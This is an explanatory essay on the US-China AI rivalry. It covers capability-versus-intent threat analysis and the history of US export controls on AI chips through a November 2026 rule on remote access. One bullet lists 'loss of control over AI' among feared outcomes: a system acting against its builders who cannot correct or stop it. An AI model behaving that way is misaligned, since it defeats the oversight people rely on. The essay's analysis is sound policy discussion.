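# Capability or Intent: What Drives the US-China Rivalry over AI, and What It Means for Restricting Chips and Models

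## What capability and intent mean, and what is being restricted

Governments conventionally judge whether another state threatens them by estimating its capability and intent. Capability is what a state could do with the means it has or could soon build, regardless of its plans. Intent is what its leaders aim to do with those means, now or later. The distinction comes from military intelligence, where it dates back to at least the 1920s, and it is now part of the argument over artificial intelligence between the United States and China. Supporters and opponents of keeping advanced AI chips out of Chinese hands often disagree less about the chips than about whether capability or intent should decide the policy.

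A case from November 2026 shows the difficulty. On November 16, as President Trump was leaving for China, the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers in third countries. The rule took effect that Thursday, the day Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how that understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

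The rule responds partly to what China can do and partly to what it intends to do. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a two-part test. A data center falls under the new control if it supplies more than a set amount of computing power, and if the customers receiving that power, or their parent companies, have their headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The computing threshold measures capability, regardless of intent. The headquarters test rests on a standing judgment about certain governments. The rule also makes a judgment about purpose by exempting systems that online retailers and social media companies use, which the Commerce Department said do not pose the same threat.

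An official could defend such a rule on either ground, but the choice affects later policy. Xi's promises at a summit should not lead officials to loosen a rule based on capability, but a believable change in Beijing's aims should lead them to loosen one based on intent.

### The two estimates

Capability includes what a state already has, such as weapons, data centers and the AI models its companies have trained, and what it could build within a few years with its factories, engineers and power supply. This potential matters a great deal in AI because chips sold this year train next year's models. Intent includes the aims leaders hold today and those they or their successors may adopt later. A government that is sincere about its current aims may still be unable to guarantee its future ones.

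Intelligence services have long distinguished capability from intent. In *Rethinking Threat*, a doctoral thesis on intelligence analysis, Vandepeer (2011) traces both concepts through declassified American, British and Australian assessments. Vandepeer also finds them in the US National Security Act of 1947, which defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments and other foreign actors. Citing the historian Michael Goodman, Vandepeer writes that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had to ask separately whether a country had the political will to attack and whether it had the practical means.

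Separating capability from intent matters because people can agree about one and disagree about the other. Around 1950, American and British analysts largely agreed about Soviet capabilities but disagreed about Soviet intentions. Vandepeer reports that Matthew Perl, who compared their papers, attributed the disagreement to the evidence they used. The Americans inferred intentions from Communist ideology, while the British also looked closely at what the Soviet Union did. Arguments about the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which governs China, involve the same choice between doctrine and conduct as evidence of intent.

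### Singer's formula

In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer put the relation into a line of near-mathematics:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Vandepeer shows that intelligence agencies were already working this way before Singer, and credits Singer with first writing the idea as an equation, which made it easy to remember. Analysts don't usually put numbers into the equation. They use it as a frame, finding out what the other side could do and what it wants to do, and worrying about the combination.

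Numbers still help show how the frame behaves. Suppose an analyst scores capability and intent from 0 to 1, where an intent of 0 means no wish to do harm and 1 means settled hostility. The scores below are invented.

| State | Capability | Intent | Perceived threat | Perceived threat if intent rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and friendly | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Weaker and less friendly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

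Both states come out at 0.09, although one has three times the means of the other. The political scientist Richard Betts, whom Vandepeer quotes, says of capability and intent that "if either one is zero, the threat is zero." A state therefore threatens nobody if it has no means, however bitter its leaders, or if it has vast means but no wish to use them.

The two states have equal scores, but the last column shows that when intent worsens by the same small amount in both, the perceived threat from the strong state doubles, while the threat from the weaker one rises by a third. Misjudging a state's aims is more dangerous when that state is more powerful. This is a large part of why some analysts prefer to watch capability, and why a country that is catching up attracts suspicion even if its leaders' aims haven't changed.

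Multiplication also treats the two estimates as independent, although they are related. Observers read capability as evidence of intent. A government that builds landing craft, for example, is presumably considering a landing. A data center is much weaker evidence because AI is dual-use, meaning that the same chips can serve civilian or military purposes. Leaders may also adopt aims that they would never have considered without the means to pursue them. And a step that one state takes to reduce another's capability may make the other more hostile. Suppose a rival scores 0.6 for capability and 0.3 for intent, which gives a product of 0.18. If a restriction cuts its capability to 0.5 but angers its leaders enough to raise intent to 0.4, the product rises to 0.20, slightly worse than before. The formula cannot establish whether American chip controls have had any such effect, which is an empirical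 question, but it does show that assessing them requires estimating their effect on intent as well as counting the chips withheld.

Both estimates change over time, but at different speeds. Greenhough notes in *The origin of threat assessment* that Singer's paper was part of a debate about disarmament, in which Singer proposed handing weapons over to the United Nations. Singer hoped to reduce the threat by reducing capability. On Greenhough's account, the Cold War threat ended instead because the Soviet Union fell, which removed the intent but left the capability. That reading is fair but incomplete, because most of the warheads passed to Russia, and three decades later Western governments were worrying about them again. Intent had almost disappeared and then returned, while the arsenal remained throughout.

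Governments have sometimes relied on having warning of such changes. An Australian defense paper of 1971, quoted by Vandepeer, judged it very unlikely that any Indonesian government in that decade would acquire either the capability or the intention to mount a serious attack on the Australian mainland, and expected years of warning if either began to change. It is far less clear how much warning AI would allow, because raising an army takes years and shows up in photographs, while switching a data center from one kind of work to another may leave no detectable sign.

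### What the United States restricts

The dispute centers on compute, the processing power that advanced chips supply to train and run AI models. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a computer runs text and other data through the model, measures how far off its predictions are, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this over an enormous amount of data. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. Other things being equal, more compute yields a more capable model. After training, compute limits how many copies of a model can work at once and how long each can spend on a problem.

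A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, so a model can lose that status within a year without changing. Developers distribute their models in two main ways. Some keep the weights, which are the model's trained parameters, on their own machines and sell access, which lets them watch how customers use the model and cut off those who abuse it. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Once the weights are published, neither the developer nor its government can recall them.

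Washington has mainly restricted chips and the equipment for making them because chips are easier to control than ideas and software, which cross borders easily, or engineers, who do so fairly easily. Chips are physical goods that officials can count and, in principle, stop at a port, and nearly all of the most advanced ones depend on American designs, software or machinery. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that selling China the H200, a powerful chip from the American company Nvidia, gives it more high-end chips than it would otherwise have, and so a greater ability to develop better frontier models. The paper also identifies a weakness in restricting chips, which is that a company can rent them over the internet without taking delivery.

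The legal instrument is the export control, which requires a seller to get a license from its government before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain foreign places or buyers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. BIS can refuse a license, grant it, or grant it with conditions, and it can announce in advance which way it leans. In January 2026, it stopped presuming refusal for exports of H200-class chips to China and began reviewing applications case by case. The conditions published in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments of a given chip to China and Macau, at half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States, and a requirement that the recipient screen remote users. American controls still apply after the first sale. Under the November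 2026 rule, as Morrison Foerster explain, a data center operator abroad may need a license to change whom its existing chips serve.

In January 2025, near the end of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) placed a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights.

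### What restrictions are meant to prevent

Supporters of restriction have several different bad outcomes in mind, and do not always say which. Five come up most often:

- Military dominance: a state uses AI to gain such an advantage in weapons, intelligence or cyberattack that it can defeat or coerce the others. This needs a hostile state, or one that may become hostile.
- AI-enabled repression: a government uses AI to watch, censor and control a population. This needs a government hostile to dissent, which may have no designs on its neighbors.
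- Misuse by third parties: criminals, terrorists or other groups get hold of a capable model and use it to do harm. This needs no hostile state, only a careless one or a published model.
- Reckless racing: developers or governments skip tests and safeguards because they fear that a rival will get there first. Fear on both sides is enough.
- Loss of control over AI: a system acts against the wishes of the people who built it, and they cannot correct or stop it. This needs no hostile human being at all.

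Official reasons for the controls include several of these. Morrison Foerster describes the long-term purpose as limiting the compute Chinese companies can get for frontier models with military and civilian uses, in an economic and military struggle between the two countries. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the January 2025 framework as an effort to keep advanced AI from malicious actors, a term that could cover criminal gangs as well as armies. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, links the November rule to growing worry about hacking and biological weapons design.

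Singer's formula fits the first outcome well, the second tolerably if the analyst asks about a government's aims toward its own people, and the other three badly. Vandepeer's main complaint is that the formula was built for clearly defined states and is too simple for shadowy groups, which is the problem with applying it to third-party misuse. The problem is more serious for racing and loss of control, because the formula gives zero threat when there is zero hostile intent, yet two well-meaning governments could each rush into an accident that neither wanted. Someone who mainly fears such an accident will care a lot about how carefully both China and the United States build AI.

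Five positions have grown out of these differences. The first is that the United States should act on what China could do with advanced AI, regardless of China's assurances, because aims can change faster than power can be taken back. The second is that the danger comes from the Chinese government's aims, and that the same chips would be much less worrying in the hands of a friendly democracy. The third is that rivalry creates the hostility each side fears, because each takes the other's precautions for preparations to attack. The fourth is that advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it, so an American lead is no protection in itself. Supporters of the fifth, most prominently Nvidia, which earns money from the sales, argue that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while restrictions push China to build a replacement.

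## How US chip rules moved from judging users to judging chips

American export law uses estimates of both intent and capability. End-use controls depend on who the buyer is and what the goods are for, so officials applying them must estimate intent. Country-wide controls cover every buyer in a country once the goods pass a technical threshold, so officials mostly have to measure capability. From the 1990s until 2022, Washington relied mainly on end-use controls in its technology trade with China. It then switched to thresholds for the chips that train AI models, and its most recent rules combine those thresholds with tests of who owns the buyer and where the chips are.

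A single rule can test both the hardware and the buyer. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, describes one from 1996 that covered high-performance computers. The Commerce Department rated the machines' capability in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and the limit for sales without a license depended on a judgment about the customer. An American company could sell a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in China without a license, but the limit for a military buyer was 2,000. A 5,000-MTOPS machine could therefore go to a Chinese bank without a license, but not to an army institute.

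### How a license decision runs

Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders a thousand AI chips. Under an end-use control, whether the American seller needs a license depends on how the customer might use them. Kot treats the "China Rule" of 2007 as the fullest statement of this approach. It listed 20 sensitive categories of goods and required a license for them only if the seller knew, had reason to suspect, or heard from the government that the goods might go to military use in China. Officials reviewing an application would then have to judge what the cloud company would do with the chips, based on its owners, its other customers and its record. Two officials could disagree about the same evidence, and an answer that was true on the day of sale could be out of date a year later.

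Under a country-wide control, the seller calculates the chip's performance from its data sheet and compares it with the limit in the regulation. If the chip exceeds the limit, the seller needs a license no matter who in China is buying. For the most powerful chips, BIS has usually applied a presumption of denial, which means it will refuse unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. The cloud company's good reputation hardly matters. This test is quicker and leaves less room for argument than judging the buyer, but it gives chip designers a precise limit to stay under, and Nvidia has designed chips to do so more than once.

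### Why buyers became hard to tell apart

The United States has not always tried to separate civilian from military buyers in China. It embargoed all trade with the country from the Korean War until 1971. In the 1980s, wanting a counterweight to the Soviet Union, it sold military equipment directly to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The separation became useful only after the PLA's crackdown on protesters in June 1989, when the United States and its European allies stopped selling China arms. American companies still wanted Chinese customers, and European companies were willing to supply them if American ones didn't. As a compromise, the United States approved dual-use sales for civilian purposes and refused those that would contribute directly and significantly to Chinese military power.

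In practice, this let nearly everything through. Kot cites an estimate that $22.6 billion of American exports to China in 2020 involved dual-use technology subject to controls, and that 97.9 percent of those exports shipped without a license.

The compromise depended on what Kot calls distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a civilian use of a technology from a military one. Kot argues that this depends partly on the technology, which most writers focus on, and partly on the country that has it, specifically how far the state can direct private companies and how closely civilian and military industry are joined. During the 1990s, both state control and the ties between civilian and military industry seemed to be weakening in China. The government was privatizing smaller state companies and giving managers more freedom, and many Americans assumed that political liberalization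 would follow. Kot thinks they overestimated the change, because the Communist Party never gave up its main means of controlling business.

China then began deliberately joining its civilian and military sectors. In 2007, the same year as the China Rule, its leader Hu Jintao proposed military-civil fusion, the policy of combining the two sectors' technology bases. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2016 and set up a central commission for it the next year. China's 2017 national AI plan called for technology to flow both ways between the sectors.

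Some of the evidence Kot collects suggests that fusion remained limited. By official Chinese figures, fewer than 3.5 percent of the relevant civilian companies took part in military development and production in 2016. But when researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, examined 343 of the PLA's AI-related contracts from 2020, they found that 60.8 percent of the 273 suppliers they identified were private technology companies. Most were small, and two-thirds had existed only since 2010. This is awkward for licensing officers, because most civilian companies have nothing to do with the army, but those that do are often young private firms with little history to check.

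### Kot's evidence and its limits

Kot argues that this blurring made end-use controls untenable and pushed Washington toward country-wide ones. He tests the argument by process tracing, which means checking whether each link between a suspected cause and its effect appears in the historical record where the theory predicts it. Kot expected American controls to tighten as Chinese civilian and military industry seemed to merge and companies seemed to fall under closer state direction. The record broadly fits, since controls loosened during the reform years and tightened under Xi.

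In the thesis, Kot also counts entries on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive specified American goods. Kot wrote a program to collect the entries and used a language model to sort them by the reason given for listing them.

| Reason for listing a Chinese organization | May 2019 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Military end use in China | 132 | 712 |
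| Diversion of goods to Russia | 2 | 132 |
| Diversion of goods elsewhere | 48 | 139 |
| Human rights abuses | 0 | 76 |

Military end use accounts for 66 percent of the increase, and Washington explicitly cited military-civil fusion in its official justifications for listing 175 Chinese companies. Listing companies one at a time had become a very large job, and a company that Washington missed, or that opened the following month, could still buy chips.

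These counts are weaker evidence than they look. They record what American officials alleged, and some companies have successfully fought such allegations. The phone maker Xiaomi, for example, sued the Defense Department over a similar list and got its name removed. The Entity List is also an export restriction, so its growth cannot independently show that suspicion of Chinese companies caused the restrictions. Kot concedes several other limits. The thesis rests on a single case, uses mostly English-language sources and leaves out how China sees American industry. Hostility toward China might also explain both the restrictions and the suspicion, by making officials more likely to restrict trade and to suspect companies of military ties. Testing that would require two periods of equal hostility but different distinguishability, and Kot doubts that such a pair exists.

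The older history suggests that being able to tell military from civilian uses matters when a government is willing to trade with a country but not to help its army. It made no difference during the embargo, when Washington wanted to deny China everything, or in the 1980s, when Washington was arming the PLA.

### October 2022: as large a lead as possible

Washington had another reason for the switch, which would have applied even if it could have identified every civilian buyer. On September 16, 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a new goal for export controls. He said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain technologies. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to "maintain as large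 of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

That standard concerns relative capability. A Chinese university that trains a better weather model narrows the lead just as a military laboratory does, whatever its intentions. But Sullivan also discussed intent in the speech. He described a competitor determined to overtake American technological leadership and willing to devote nearly limitless resources to it, and he cited the recent sanctions on Russia as proof that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time. Other officials described a narrower purpose. Kot quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who said that November that the measures were aimed at China's military capacity and that Washington was not seeking a decoupling. Both purposes called for much the same rule in 2022, so the rule doesn't show which mattered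 more.

The rule came three weeks after the speech, on October 7. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already sent Nvidia and AMD notices in late August limiting some of their exports (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, 2022). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) extended the limits to the whole industry and put advanced chips, and computers containing them, on the control list. A companion BIS summary (2022) lists weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses as the reasons.

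The rule's end-use half required a license for goods going to supercomputers or chip factories in China. But it defined a supercomputer by its calculating power within a given volume of space, so a climate institute's machine met the definition as easily as a missile designer's. Officials therefore had to check capability, even though the rule was still formally about use. The export control specialists Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, whom Kot quotes, describe the thinking behind the rule as a belief that an advanced Chinese chip industry was itself a security risk, "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use."

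Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The exchange rate matters when many chips train one model. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Nvidia then made and legally sold a version for China, the A800, that calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second.

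### October 2023: the formula

BIS responded in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange limit and relying on processing power. The measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can do each second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what an AI model does. The formula includes a 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, so including bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just by using shorter numbers.

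Take Nvidia's H200. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but that figure assumes a shortcut that skips zeros, which the formula excludes. Without it the chip does 1,979 trillion operations, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates:

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The H200 runs at half the speed with 16-bit numbers, but its score is the same. That score is more than three times the 2023 limit of 4,800.

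Buyers could get around a limit on single chips by combining many smaller ones, so the 2023 rule also used performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needed a license if its density reached 5.92. BIS also set a lower band for chips that sellers could ship only under license or after notifying the government. A chip fell into this band if its TPP reached 2,400 and its density reached 1.6, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and its density reached 3.2.

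Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under both parts of the lower band.

The 2023 rule was also the first of these to restrict sales outside China based on who owned the buyer. Since it took effect that November, sellers have needed a license to supply the most advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS calls these countries Group D:5. Kot notes that the 2023 update referred explicitly to military-civil fusion.

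### 2025: two reversals

By the end of the Biden administration, officials worried about chips reaching China through other countries, and about how much computing power those countries should have. In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security began letting data centers abroad seek advance approval as trusted users. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 15, 2025, extended this into a worldwide system and also covered the weights of some models. As Kot explains, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. China was in the third, and countries in the second had to guard against chips leaking to China.

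According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, if a company without trusted status got a license to bring chips into a country, the chips' total processing performance (TPP) would count against that country's total allowance. Once the company earned trusted status, it would no longer need a license for each purchase and would have its own allowance, separate from the country's. The formula still measured hardware, but a company's trustworthiness now affected how much hardware it could have.

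None of this was ever put to the test, because the Trump administration set the rule aside in May 2025.

The administration had meanwhile changed its mind about the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the chip now needed a license for China, as did any chip that matched its speed in exchanging data with memory or with other chips. The H20's TPP was still under the published limits, but meeting those limits did not guarantee a sale. TPP does not measure how fast a chip exchanges data with memory, and the H20 did this faster than the far more powerful H100, which made it good at running trained models. The government's stated reason concerned use, since the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the administration reversed itself and said it would grant licenses, and in August President Trump announced that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue.

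### January 2026: a higher ceiling, with conditions

Under the H200 rule, which took effect on January 15, 2026, BIS will consider individual applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). The H20 had been so useful because of its memory bandwidth. The table applies both limits to four chips, using scores calculated from the manufacturers' figures.

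| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The notice names the H200 and MI325X as examples, and the TPP limit is less than half a percent above the MI325X's TPP. Officials seem to have first chosen the chips they were willing to sell and then set the limits to fit. The earlier controls still determine whether a chip needs a license, while the new limits determine whether an application has a chance of approval.

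A seller whose chips pass the technical test must also meet conditions about the buyer, set out in the Federal Register text, that a licensing officer in 2007 would have recognized. The seller must certify that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use and that no such user will reach them over the internet. It must also describe the physical security of the buyer's site and list any remote customers from China, Russia and six other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may pass the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the license, unless BIS agrees. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to check that the chips perform as the application describes, but nobody can test a promise about use in the same way.

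Neither explanation for the 2022 switch fully fits this rule. If the only problem were telling civilian buyers from military ones, good enough evidence that a buyer is civilian should make a B200 sale possible, but those sales still face a presumption of denial. If the aim were simply the largest possible lead, BIS would presumably have kept refusing the H200.

The rule also limits individual review to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial for H200s that could get individual review if exported to its parent in Shanghai. The same company would control the same chips in either case, so capability can't explain the difference.

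### May and November 2026: who owns the buyer

Sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries soon came into dispute. The Diffusion Rule had moved the license requirement for some chips from one part of the regulations to another. When the administration stopped enforcing the rule, some sellers wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere obtained advanced chips during this period. On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo began circulating in Washington, alleging that Chinese companies now faced no restrictions at all. Two days later, BIS issued guidance that sellers must still get a license if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country, wherever the buyer is. BIS says it had enforced this requirement continuously since November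 2023. Tech Times cites a Bloomberg report that some officials privately disagreed.

The guidance dealt with companies that bought chips abroad, but a company could also rent them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* gives the example of Megaspeed International, which built data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies. Megaspeed owned the chips, and they never entered China.

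The rule of November 16, 2026, which tests both computing power and headquarters, covers this arrangement. The threshold is 12 million TPP, counted across all of a data center's customers that fail the headquarters test. That equals about 758 H200s at 15,832 TPP each, or about 333 of the newer B200s, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. Morrison Foerster notes that data centers networked to work as one count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work between linked buildings. Operators that were already over the limit have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

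The rule's second part depends on location. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau considers diversion from those countries unusually likely. American companies operating there are exempt if the seller files certain reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, reports that the Commerce Secretary also has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards.

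The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the remote-access control a logical extension of existing controls, but the department does not seem to have chosen it freely. The bureau's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, called that unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule to the end.

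With these ownership and location tests, Washington is judging users again, but by a different standard. Under the China Rule, officials wanted to know whether a particular company was working for the PLA, and a company that wasn't could hope to show it. The headquarters test is much easier to apply, but a Chinese company can do almost nothing to pass it. The test treats a Shanghai video-game studio that rents a thousand H200s in Johor the same as a supplier of targeting software. This is consistent with Kot's account. If officials believe that Beijing can direct any Chinese company, they will look to Beijing's intentions and learn little from the company's own record. A Paris studio could rent the same chips in the same building without counting toward the 12 million, even though the chips' TPP would be identical.

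## The view that capability decides

On the view that capability decides, a prudent government plans against what a rival could do. An official can therefore defend a rule that ignores a Chinese company's record without claiming to know what Beijing wants. The argument is much older than AI, and one of its best-known early versions was about battleships.

### Crowe's memorandum

In January 1907, Eyre Crowe, an official at the British Foreign Office, wrote the secret *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany* for the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey. Germany had a powerful army and was building a large navy. Crowe offered two explanations for its conduct. Germany might be deliberately seeking to dominate Europe and the seas, which would eventually threaten Britain's existence. Or it might have no such plan and simply be pursuing trade and influence wherever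 it peacefully could, leaving open whether it would later take more.

Crowe found evidence for both. Germany's persistence in building its navy suggested a plan. But a government with such a plan should have kept Britain friendly until the fleet was ready, and Germany had instead spent two decades picking quarrels.

He then argued that there was "no actual necessity" for Britain to choose between the explanations. Unplanned expansion could become deliberate at any stage, and German dominance would be just as dangerous to its neighbors if Germany had not planned it. German assurances did not settle the matter either, because they might be "honestly given but incapable of fulfilment."

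Crowe's advice was milder than this reasoning might suggest. He thought Britain should let Germany build its fleet, partly because dictating to the Germans would make them more likely to persevere. Britain should build two ships for every German one until the Germans saw that the contest was hopeless. It should accept Germany's peaceful expansion and resist only when British or allied interests suffered. Crowe also did not want Germany to be weak, since France and Russia might then dominate Europe.

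A government that accepts Crowe's reasoning has a reason to stay ahead, but it still has to choose between building more, as Crowe recommended, and holding its rival back, as chip controls do. Crowe did think intent mattered, and much of the memorandum is about German conduct, which he compared to a blackmailer's. But he argued that Britain did not have to settle the question of intent before acting.

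### Mearsheimer's argument

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer developed a general theory, offensive realism, that makes this kind of caution a rule for all great powers. He applied it to China in *The Gathering Storm* (2010). The argument runs as follows:

1. No authority stands above states, so a state under attack cannot count on anyone to rescue it.
2. Great powers have forces that they could use to attack one another.
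3. No state can be certain of another's intentions, and it knows even less about what they will be in ten years.
4. States want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do it.
5. Each therefore has reason to fear the others, and is safest when it is much stronger than they are.
6. Great powers therefore try to dominate their own region, and to stop any other power from dominating a different one.

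Mearsheimer puts the most effort into the third step. He argues that leaders' assurances prove little, because leaders sometimes lie to foreigners. A state could try to show good faith by buying only defensive weapons, but diplomats at the 1932 Disarmament Conference could not agree on whether tanks and aircraft carriers were offensive or defensive. China's restraint up to 2010 also proved little, because China did not yet have the power to behave otherwise. Sebastian Rosato, another political scientist, has since defended a similarly pessimistic view about reading intentions.

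An earlier debate published by the Carnegie Endowment (2004) illustrates the difficulty. Mearsheimer's opponent, former US national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought China could rise peacefully, partly because its leaders seemed to realize that trying to dislodge the United States would be futile. That may have been a fair reading of the leaders at the time, but Xi Jinping took over the party eight years later, and nobody could have learned his aims by studying theirs.

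Mearsheimer expected a stronger China to try to push American forces out of Asia, much as the United States had pushed European powers out of the Western Hemisphere. He thought China was more likely to dictate terms to its neighbors than to conquer them. He also expected the United States to respond aggressively.

The premises support the conclusion less firmly than the numbered steps suggest. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz began with similar assumptions and reached different conclusions, as E-International Relations points out. Waltz thought states usually want enough power to be safe, and that a state seeking much more would drive others to unite against it. The third step is also ambiguous. No government can be certain of another's aims, but one that puts the chance of hostility at 1 percent should behave differently from one that puts it at 60 percent. Mearsheimer needs the much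 stronger claim that the uncertainty is too deep for such estimates to be worth relying on. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, he has said that his theory accounts for about 75 percent of global relations and that he hopes China's rise falls in the other 25 percent.

### What a small yearly risk adds up to

Even if a government's intentions are fairly easy to read, its rivals have a reason to plan against its capability. Its aims can change after a death, a coup or an election, while a navy or a chip industry takes many years to build. A rival that waits for clear evidence of hostility may not have time to catch up.

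Suppose a rival is peaceful today, and that each year there is a 3 percent chance that it turns hostile. The chance that it does so at least once in 20 years is:

1 − (1 − 0.03)^20 = 1 − 0.54 = 0.46

So a risk of 3 percent a year, which looks small in any one year, comes to about 46 percent over two decades. The 3 percent is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Yearly chance of turning hostile | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
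|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

This calculation assumes that a rival that turns hostile stays hostile. If it instead has a 10 percent chance of becoming peaceful again each year, the chance that it is hostile in year 20 is only about 22 percent, although the chance that it has been hostile at some point by then is still 46 percent. Which figure matters depends on how much damage a hostile government could do in a few years. The 22 percent figure matters for tariffs, because the other side can wait for a better government. But if the rival could use a brief period of hostility to gain permanent control, the 46 percent figure matters.

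The sum also treats the yearly risk as fixed, but Mearsheimer believes that power itself changes behavior. Gowan's *A Calculus of Power* quotes him as writing that a state with a marked advantage is likely to behave more aggressively because it has "the capability as well as ..." If he's right, the yearly risk rises as a country gets stronger, which supports planning against capability.

But precautions might also raise the risk. If restrictions embittered the rival enough to raise the yearly chance from 3 to 4 percent, the chance over 20 years would rise from 46 to 56 percent. Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND makes a related objection in *Shaping China's Ambitions* (2022). He doubts that aggressive Chinese ambitions are unavoidable, and argues that American policy that assumes they are could make the rivalry more dangerous. This is close to the security dilemma, in which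 one state's precautions make another less safe.

### Why a sincere promise may not help

The problem so far has been that one government cannot be sure of another's motives. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) showed that two states could end up fighting even if each understood the other's motives perfectly and those motives never changed. This is a commitment problem, because a state cannot make a binding promise now that it won't use greater power later. Both sides may prefer a peaceful deal to war, but no court will enforce the deal.

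The simplest case is an advantage in striking first. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather leave the other alone than have a shootout, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. Each has a 70 percent chance of winning if it attacks first, but only a 30 percent chance if the other does, and each would lose 0.15 from fighting, whoever wins. By attacking first, either state can expect 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. Each therefore needs at least 55 percent of the prize to stay peaceful, which adds up to 110 percent, so no division can satisfy both. In Fearon's general version, no peaceful division is stable when the advantage of going first is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

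A rising power creates the same problem over a longer period. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a rising state that wants to promise not to exploit its future strength, and a declining state that wants to accept that promise. Both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, so the declining state may attack while it still can.

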